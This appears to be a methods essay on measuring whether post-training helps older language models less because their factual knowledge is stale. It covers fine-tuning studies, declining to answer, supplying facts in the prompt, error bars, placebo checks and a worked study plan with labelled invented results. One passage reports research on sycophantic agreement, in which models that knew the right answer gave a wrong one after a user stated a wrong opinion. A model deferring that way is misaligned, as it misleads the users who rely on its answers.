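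*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests how tuning data affects a model's answer about one dated fact, the current year. Across ten prompts, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15. After supervised fine-tuning on Ai2's data, in which 2023 is the most common year, the average was 2023 with no variation. The researchers then fine-tuned new copies on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. With a shift of 200 years, the model gave 2223, which it can't have learned in pretraining.

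The current year is unusually easy for a model to pick up this way, because evidence for it appears throughout the tuning set. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied more ordinary facts, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times with varying worked examples, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

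Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The researchers trained for 50 passes to make sure it had learned them all. Even then, learning new facts did not help the model answer questions about other facts it didn't know. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

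An ordinary tuning run probably adds few facts beyond those repeated in its data. A researcher who has the data can search it for the test answers and drop the affected questions. If the data is private, the researcher can use questions about events between the two cutoff dates as a check, because the base model can answer them only by guessing.

### Which year's answer a model reports

A web corpus contains many years' answers to the same question, so a model may have been trained on the current answer and still give an old one. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. It scored each model's answers against the correct answers for each year using F1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Llama 2's answers best matched the correct answers for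 2019, although its pretraining text runs to September 2022.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. To avoid teaching new facts, they picked the questions on which the base model's sampled answers came closest to the right one. They also drew the training and test questions from different Wikipedia pages.

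| Version of Llama 2 70B | F1 against 2022 answers | F1 against the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no year in the prompt | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Base model, prompt with the year and 2022 examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the latest answer it knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 2, an assistant with ordinary instruction tuning | 16.2 | 50.1 |

Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the model's score for that year by 10.7 points but hardly changed its score for the best-fitting year. The model gave about as many answers that had been right at some time as before, but more of them were right for 2022. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the improvement was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions.

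Tülu 2 starts from the same base model, and its gain on 2022 answers is −1.0. Two recipes can therefore differ by 11.7 points in their gain on current facts, even with identical pretraining knowledge. D is too large by roughly that amount if only the recent pair's recipe favours current answers, and too small if only the older pair's does.

Subtracting a control task does not help, because a time-invariant question has the same answer in every year, so the model does not have to choose between answers from different years. The whole 11.7 points would stay in the triple difference. The bias would also look much like staleness, since the older post-trained model would give answers that were once correct, which makes an outdated answer weaker evidence of stale knowledge than it seems.

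Developers can cause such shifts without meaning to. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a widely used public question set, the model's answers moved towards 2017, perhaps because the set was built from information of about that age. Deliberately tuning the model to 2010 raised its score on that year's answers to 2.8 times the base model's. Sharing one old recipe across vintages, as He and colleagues did when they gave every ChronoGPT model the same screened instructions, might pull the recent pair's answers backwards in the same way.

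Naming the year in the prompt removes much of the problem. With a prompt that gave the year and five examples with 2022 answers, the base model scored 27.4, only half a point below the fine-tuned model. It also helps to score every answer against all years, as Zhao and colleagues did, and record which year it fits.

In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) changed which year a model's answers reflected without any training. They ran a phrase such as "2022" through Llama 2, recorded the activations, and added a scaled copy to the activations for a question. When asked for Japan's current prime minister, the 7-billion-parameter model preferred Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the 2022 activations added, it preferred Fumio Kishida.

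This steering raised scores by up to 10 points compared with a plain question and up to 5 compared with a question that named the year. The weights stayed the same, so the newer answers must already have been in the model. Govindan and colleagues also note that when the right answer is a year, the overlap score gives about half credit to almost any recent year. The scores for the best-fitting year therefore probably overstate what Llama 2 knows.

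Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how the year in a prompt affects which answer a model gives, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", they took the internal state at the end of the player's name from one year's prompt and inserted it into another year's. The first year's club became more likely and the second year's less likely, while the probabilities of his other clubs barely changed. The study kept only facts for which a model gave correct, different answers for at least two years. It therefore shows how selection works when a model has stored both answers, but not how often that happens or whether post-training changes it.

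### Guessing and declining

Post-training also affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unknown facts damaged the model's use of facts it already had. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model fine-tuned on facts that the base model sometimes got right fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%.

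Across all their mixtures, a simple equation described accuracy fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact hurt performance about as much as learning a known one helped. A similar equation with smaller effects held for kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

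This complicates using one recipe for both pairs. A recipe written in 2024 contains more facts that are new to a 2020 base model than to a 2024 one, so it might make the older model worse even at old facts. Suppose this lowers the older pair's scores by 4 points on all factual questions, and missing facts lower them by another 10 on time-sensitive ones. D is then 14 on time-sensitive questions and 4 on time-invariant factual ones, so T is 10. If the control were arithmetic instead, its D would presumably be zero and T would be 14.

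Both figures are defensible, because fresher knowledge would have prevented both losses. But staleness can then lower scores on time-invariant questions, which the triple difference assumes it cannot do. In practice the effect may be small. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy, and Llama 3's developers chose tuning examples that agreed with what the base model knew. The experiment also used only one model and short answers.

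Later work helps to explain the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions are much like the responses in its tuning examples about unfamiliar facts. The model guesses if those responses were confident answers, and would presumably decline if they were "I don't know".

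Gekhman and colleagues tried the second option. In a training set of half known and half unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the altered set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right.

The second model answered 36.3% of all questions correctly and 22.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 41.3%. The first answered 43.0% correctly and 57.0% incorrectly. Both came from the same base model, but if a declined answer counts as an error, declining lowered the second model's accuracy by 6.7 points. Declining also avoided more than half of the first model's wrong answers.

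### How declining can imitate a vintage effect

Suppose two post-trained models, one recent and one older, have identical knowledge and face the same 100 time-sensitive questions. Each reliably knows 50 answers, has an even chance of being right on 30 more, and has no chance on the other 20. The recent model always answers, so it gets 65 right on average. The older model was trained to decline unless it reliably knows the answer, so it gets 50 right. Before post-training, both base models answered everything and got 40 right.

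| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either base model | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Older post-trained model | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Recent post-trained model | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Older pair's change | +10 | −60 | +50 |
| Recent pair's change | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| D | +15 | +35 | −50 |

A researcher who counts declined answers as errors sees only the first column, where D is 15. The control may not remove the effect. Suppose both models reliably know 80 of 100 time-invariant answers and have an even chance on 10 more. The recent model gets 85 right and the older one 80. If their base models again had equal scores, D is 5 on these questions and T is 10. The older pair therefore appears to have lost 10 points to staleness, although it has lost none.

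Each model's counts add up to 100, so the three values of D must add up to zero. If both models always answered and staleness had caused the difference, D would be +15 for correct answers and −15 for wrong ones. Here D is positive for both, because post-training added more correct answers in the recent pair but removed fewer wrong ones. This suggests that the recent model is simply more likely to answer.

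Real cases will be harder to interpret when the older model is stale and declines on exactly the facts it lacks. D would then be +15 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and −15 for declined ones. These counts show that declining accounts for the gap, but not whether the model knew the answers. Asking the model for its best guess whenever it declines would help. In the invented case, about 15 of the 50 guesses would be right, and the gap would close.

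Leaving declined questions out of the score favours the model that declines, so it doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the older model would score 100% and the recent one 65%. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, leaving them out turns a deficit of 6.7 points into a lead of 18.8.

### Stored information that the answer does not use

A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect, and post-training can change this. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to make the same judgement from the models' internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not.

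Post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock measured this with a statistic from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of AI texts that a model calls AI, F is the share of human texts that it calls AI, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A general preference for one answer moves H and F together, so d′ mainly reflects how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. It fell by 0.34. For a model with no preference between the answers, that is equivalent to falling from 50% correct to about 43%.

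Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes could identify true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. Laubrock studied this correction in four models by swapping internal states between the base and post-trained versions. From the middle layers onwards, the correction depended on the states at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model, so post-training had changed the stored information to some extent.

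These results bear only indirectly on dated facts. The authorship task requires no recall, because the evidence about who wrote a text is in the text. The truth task is more relevant, because judging whether a statement is true usually requires some stored knowledge. But the models judged supplied statements instead of producing a name or number, and the experiment did not vary the age of the facts.

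If the effect carries over, its direction depends on which base model uses its stored knowledge less well. That might be the older one, which has been trained less on answering questions. Post-training would then improve answers more in the older pair, and D would be too small. To check, a researcher could train probes on all four models to separate current from outdated statements, then test the probes on held-out facts. If a model's probe works but its answers are wrong, the model has the information but doesn't use it.

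### Putting the facts in the prompt

A researcher can test more directly whether missing facts explain D by putting a short passage with the current answer before each question. If the difference between the two pairs' gains disappears, missing facts are a likely cause. The method needs no retraining, but it can also make a cautious model less likely to decline.

But the score now depends on how well each model reads the passage and whether it trusts the passage over its memory. The second problem affects the two pairs differently, because a passage that says NATO has 32 members contradicts the older model and agrees with the recent one. Suppose a model uses the passage on a share r of the questions and otherwise answers from memory, where it is right with probability m. Its score is then

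r + (1 − r)m

Suppose post-training raises r from 0.5 to 0.8 in both pairs. On facts that have changed, the older model's memory is always wrong, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The recent model's memory is right 40% of the time before post-training and 65% afterwards, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 93%. D is therefore 23 − 30, or −7 points, even though both pairs improved equally at reading.

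Passages about events after both vintages, or about invented facts like the biography of Dr. Fantasy, would avoid this. Neither model could then recall the correct answer from memory, so both would go from 50% to 80% and D would be zero. A nonzero D would suggest that post-training taught one model to use a passage better than it taught the other.

A model may also score high on such a test because it tends to repeat whatever the prompt asserts. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that three post-trained models answered correctly on their own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, restored most of the correct answers and barely changed accuracy when no opinion was stated.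 The model therefore still had the right answer available when the prompt led it to give a wrong one.

A post-training recipe that makes a model more deferential could raise its score on supplied facts without making it better at reading. Chen and colleagues did not test base models, and a model may treat a document differently from a user's opinion. Adding some passages with obvious errors about facts that don't change over time would show how much each model defers.

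Search-augmented systems routinely put retrieved web pages into prompts, but no published study appears to have supplied recent facts in the prompt to base and post-trained models of two vintages. The closest experiment, in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, supplied only the date. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model with a prompt that stated the year, then changed that year to each of 351 targets between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the target 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tense, as in "In 2030 there will", matched the target only 1.7% of the time.

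A supplied fact can evidently change the direct answer without changing related assumptions. An older model that has just read that NATO has 32 members may answer "32" and still name North Macedonia, which joined in 2020, as the newest member. The effect of a supplied date also varied greatly between models. Other post-trained models correctly repeated between 23% of targets, for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and 100%, for three of the Qwen 3.5 models. If the older pair resembled that Gemma model and the recent pair resembled those Qwen models, the same sentence in the prompt would help the recent pair far more.

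## How precise the estimate is and how to test its assumptions

Every comparison so far, including the one that supplies facts in the prompt, produces a difference between average scores, and part of that difference is due to chance. Each subtraction adds more random error. A triple difference combines eight average scores, so it is much less precise than any one of them.

### Sampling error in eight scores

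Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 points. Adding or subtracting independent scores adds up their variances, which are the squares of their standard errors. Eight scores from eight separate samples of 500 questions therefore give T a standard error of

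√8 × 2.24 = 6.3 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, to either side of the estimate, so the triple difference of 7 points in the first invented example could easily be due to chance.

Giving all four models the same questions helps, because models tend to fail on the same ones. For each question, the researcher computes

d = (RP − RB) − (OP − OB)

where R and O stand for the recent and older pair, P and B for post-trained and base, and each term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. D is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. The variance of d is

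Var(d) = Var(RP) + Var(RB) + Var(OP) + Var(OB)

− 2[Cov(RP, RB) + Cov(OP, OB) + Cov(RP, OP) + Cov(RB, OB)]

+ 2[Cov(RP, OB) + Cov(RB, OP)]

If all four variances equal σ² and every two models' answers have the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to 4σ²(1 − ρ).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' answers was about equal to the variance of one model's answers, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. The table shows how this ρ affects the errors with 500 questions of each kind.

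| Quantity | Standard error, separate questions | 95% interval | Standard error, same questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| Gain | 3.2 | ±6.2 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| D | 4.5 | ±8.8 | 3.2 | ±6.2 |
| T | 6.3 | ±12.4 | 4.5 | ±8.8 |

The last subtraction doesn't have this reduction in error, because the time-sensitive and time-invariant sets contain different questions and their errors still add. The reduction in the earlier subtractions may also be smaller in practice, because Wang's rule comes from models with similar accuracy, and a base model that often writes answers the grader can't parse will agree less with its post-trained version.

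A paired bootstrap gives the same interval without the algebra. The researcher draws 500 time-sensitive questions at random with replacement, keeps all four models' answers to each, and computes D. The researcher then does the same with the time-invariant questions and subtracts that D from the first to get one simulated T. The interval is the middle 95% of the simulated values from 10,000 repetitions.

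If several questions concern the same fact, such as NATO's enlargement, the researcher should resample whole facts rather than individual questions, because the answers are not independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when a test contains several paraphrases of each.

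Asking each model the same question several times also reduces the error, because a model that samples its words at random may answer correctly on one attempt and not the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated tests of nine models 20 times and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. In Wang's comparisons, the noise from random sampling was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and on MATH500 it was more than twice as large. If it were exactly twice as large here, averaging four answers per question would reduce the standard error of T from 4.5 to 2.8 points. Making the sampling less random is not a good substitute because it changes the behaviour under study, and in one example Miller gives, it triples the part of the variance that averaging can't remove.

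A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With one answer per question, detecting a T of 7 points with that probability would take about 3,200 questions in each cell if every cell had its own questions, or about 1,600 questions of each kind if all models answered the same ones.

### Why more questions are not enough

With a million questions, a researcher could measure almost exactly how these four models differ, but would still have only one base model per vintage to support a claim about vintages. Economists have the same problem when they compare two states. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, explains that a shock common to everyone in a state does not average out, however many residents one surveys. In a language model, the common shock is the chance variation in a training run, such as the random starting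 weights and the order of the training text.

Suppose this luck moves each model's score on each kind of task independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of T then can't fall below 5.7 points (√8 × 2), however many questions are used. This is close to a worst case, because luck that raises a model's scores on both kinds of task cancels in T, and a post-trained model may share some of its base model's luck, which cancels in the gain.

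Estimates of how much scores vary by chance between training runs differ widely. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.45 points on TriviaQA and 0.60 on Natural Questions, two tests of factual recall, but 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points from starting weights or data order in models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the same scale as DatedGPT.

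Post-training results also depend partly on chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed. On a 1,000-question benchmark, the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error of ±3.4 points. A bootstrap over questions does not capture this variation, because a different seed can shift the answers to many questions together.

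### The scatter in DatedGPT's scores

The twelve DatedGPT base models show what such noise can look like. Their IFEval scores range from 10.9 to 19.8, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The 2016, 2017 and 2018 models score 12.6, 19.8 and 15.7, and it seems unlikely that adding a year of web text each time caused both the rise and the fall. IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance in individual answers would give a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Yan and colleagues trained only one model per year, so we can't tell how much of this remainder comes from luck in training and how much from real differences between each year's web pages.

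The gains vary just as much. D on IFEval ranges from −5.7 to +4.4 points between vintages only a year apart, even though IFEval doesn't test knowledge of recent facts. Given that range, the D of +5.9 between the 2013 and 2024 models is unremarkable.

The direct remedy is to train several base models per vintage with different seeds, post-train each one, and treat each base model and its post-trained version as one observation. The bootstrap then has to resample these pairs as well as the questions, as *The MultiBERTs* (2021) did for repeated versions of BERT, an early Google language model. Repeated runs also reveal outliers that a single run could not. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters, and found that most runs developed similarly but a few were outliers.

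When repeating full training runs is too expensive, the variation among checkpoints of a single run gives a rough idea of the noise. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights or data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between these models closely tracked the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run. Another option is to repeat only the end of pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of the last 10%, each on different text. Scores on the easier ARC questions varied by 1.3 points, while the average over ten tests varied by only 0.2. These figures probably understate the variation between full runs, since all three versions share their first 90%.

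### What each check can detect

Noise makes an estimate vague, while a failed assumption makes it wrong. These checks look for the second problem.

| Check | Result to expect if stale knowledge is the cause | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo: two pairs of equal vintage | D and T near zero | Noise or differences between developers can imitate an effect |
| D on time-invariant tasks | Near zero | Unequal recipes, partial treatment or measurement errors |
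| Points, logarithms and log-odds | The same sign on each | The conclusion depends on the choice of scale |
| A series of vintages | The gain changes steadily with vintage | One unusual model produced the two-point result |
| Questions grouped by the date of the fact | D is large only for facts dated between the two cutoffs | A general advantage, or recent facts in the tuning data |

It is safer to count a placebo as passed only when there is evidence that the bias is small, rather than whenever its result is not statistically significant. If the placebo and the main comparison are equally precise and share the same bias, a bias that the placebo test would miss half the time will also produce a statistically significant false effect half the time. The review of difference-in-differences warns against the equivalent habit in economics of relying on non-significant results. To test whether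 the bias is small, the researcher fixes a margin in advance, say 5 points, and the placebo passes only if its whole 95% interval lies within that margin. With a standard error of 4.5 points, even a placebo estimate of zero would fail, because its interval would extend about 9 points on each side.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fixed margins of this kind in advance to measure how optimizing the way a model runs affects its output quality. Kaplan's method also included a null test on two samples from the same model and positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that show the method can detect one. As a positive control for stale knowledge, a researcher could continue pretraining a copy of the older base model on documents that contain some of the newer facts, then apply the usual post-training recipe. The gain on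 questions about those facts should rise towards the recent pair's.

The check on time-invariant tasks uses the same numbers as the triple difference, but T is not always better than D. *Matched Triple-Differences* (2026) explains that neither design's assumption implies the other's. If D on the time-sensitive tasks was already unbiased, subtracting a biased control makes the estimate worse. Both values of D therefore belong in the results alongside T.

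Fitting a trend to all the vintages makes better use of noisy models than comparing only the first and last. A straight line through DatedGPT's twelve IFEval gains rises by 0.38 points a year, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.80. Over eleven years that comes to about 4 points, compared with 5.9 from the first and last models alone. Stale facts can't explain this rise on IFEval, so a trend alone is weak evidence of an effect of stale knowledge.

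Dating the facts helps separate staleness from other differences between models better than the trend alone. If a fact changed in 2017, the gain should jump at about the 2017 vintage, and if it changed in 2021, the jump should come four vintages later. Better web text or a lucky run might raise a model's gain, but neither would make the jump move with the date of the fact. DatedGPT suits this test well. Yan and colleagues found that the perplexity of news headlines starts to rise at each model's cutoff, so the jumps should be fairly sharp. Small bins make the estimate imprecise, though: with 100 questions in a bin, D has a standard error of about 7 points even when all models share the questions. A study with two vintages should therefore probably use only three bins, covering facts that changed before, between and after the cutoffs.

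### How unequal the gains would have to be

No check can prove that the bias is zero, so it helps to work out how large a bias would overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a method for this in economics. A researcher assumes that any violation of parallel trends after a policy is at most M times the largest violation observed before it. Setting M to zero gives the usual assumption of parallel trends, and larger values widen the interval for the effect. The largest M at which the interval still excludes zero is the breakdown value.

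For example, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports breakdown values of 0.30 for its estimated effect on daily comments on Reddit and 0.50 for daily commenters. The result for comments therefore stops being significant if the trends diverged by just over 30% of the largest earlier shift.

Model pairs have no earlier periods, but the method works with any placebo estimate as long as the researcher is willing to use it to bound the bias. Let b be the largest placebo T, ignoring its sign, and w the half-width of the 95% interval for the real T. The result holds while

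|T| − w − M × b > 0

so the breakdown value is roughly (|T| − w)/b. Rambachan and Roth's own intervals are more careful, because they also allow for error in the placebo estimates. For D, the same formula applies with placebo values of D. In the DatedGPT example, b is 5.7, so the D of 5.9 would have a breakdown value of only about 1.0 even with no sampling error at all.

The choice of placebo matters more than the formula. Two pairs that differ only in their random seeds reveal chance variation but no systematic bias, so a high breakdown value against them is easy to reach. A pair whose developers filtered their text differently is a harder and more useful comparison. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method to let researchers weight some placebo periods more than others, and a similar weighting could favour the harder pair here.

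Even a demanding placebo test that uses pairs of equal vintage can miss a bias. Practice on test formats grew between 2020 and 2024, so two pairs from the same year might have the same bias while the older and recent pairs have different ones. The review's analogy is a policy that takes effect just as a recession begins, when earlier, calmer years are a poor guide to what else could have changed. It is therefore worth giving the required bias in points too, so that readers can compare it with the 7 or 17 points by which newer models gained less in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

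### A study plan for a base model from before ChatGPT

If base models from 2020 score poorly on current questions after post-training, the cause could be stale knowledge or a post-training recipe that works badly on older models. The plan below would separate these two explanations.

The researcher pretrains three base models on text up to September 2020 and three on text up to December 2024, with different seeds but the same architecture, filters, size and number of tokens. Seven billion parameters and 210 billion tokens would be reasonable, since Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 42.7% on TriviaQA at that scale, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall. One DatedGPT run took about 2,000 hours on A100 processors, and a run of this size would need around 11 times as much computation. A seventh base model, also with the 2024 cutoff but trained on differently filtered text, provides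 the demanding placebo. A version that needs less computation would take a released base model from 2020, train only one recent model to match it, and use checkpoints to gauge noise.

All seven base models get the same post-training examples in the same order, and none of the examples contains anything from after September 2020. The researcher compares several learning rates on a separate set of questions, then uses one rate for all seven models.

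The researcher takes 2,000 questions from a database with dated entries. The answers to 1,000 of them changed between the two cutoffs. The other 1,000 cover the same subjects and have the same form of answer, but their answers did not change. The researcher uses models outside the study to confirm this split. Another 500 questions concern changes after December 2024. The researcher gives every model the same fixed prompt, with worked examples that show only the format, and has it answer each question four times. If a model declines to answer, the researcher asks for its best guess.

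**Decision rules.** The researcher publishes these before testing any model:

- If the 95% interval for T lies entirely within ±5 points, staleness made little difference to the gain.
- Otherwise, staleness reduced the older pairs' gain if the interval lies above zero, the breakdown value is at least 1, and T is also positive in log-odds.
- The recipe works on the older base models if they gain at least 10 points on time-invariant questions and the interval for D on those questions lies within ±5.
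- A result that meets none of these conditions is inconclusive.

Here are invented results, averaged over the three pairs of each vintage.

| Pairs | Time-sensitive: base → post-trained | Gain | Time-invariant: base → post-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 24 → 38 | 14 | 36 → 58 | 22 |
| Recent | 40 → 66 | 26 | 39 → 62 | 23 |
| D | | 12 | | 1 |

T is 12 − 1, or 11 points. Suppose each D has a standard error of 1.2 points, which includes variation from the choice of questions and between training runs. The standard error of T is then √2 × 1.2, or 1.7 points. With only three pairs per vintage, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, so we use 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for T is 6.3 to 15.7 points, and the interval for D on time-invariant questions is −2.3 to 4.3 points.

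Among the placebo comparisons, which use models of equal vintage, the largest T is 4 points, for the model with differently filtered text. Bias would have to exceed 6.3 points, about 1.6 times that placebo, before the interval reached zero, so the breakdown value is about 1.6. In log-odds, T is +0.37. On the questions about changes after December 2024, D is 0.5 points, so there is no sign that the recent pairs gain more on facts that neither vintage could know.

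Under the published rules, we can conclude that staleness reduced the older pairs' gain and that the recipe works on the older base models. The post-trained models differ by 28 points on time-sensitive questions. Of that gap, 16 points existed before post-training and 12 arose during it, and staleness accounts for about 11 of those 12. Post-training also multiplied every base score by about the same factor, between 1.58 and 1.65, which fits the expressed-knowledge model.

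The conclusion would change if the older pairs had gained only 8 points on time-invariant questions, from 36% to 44%. D would then be 15 and T would be −3, with an interval that includes zero. Although the time-sensitive scores would be the same, the more likely explanation would be that the recipe works badly on the older base models.
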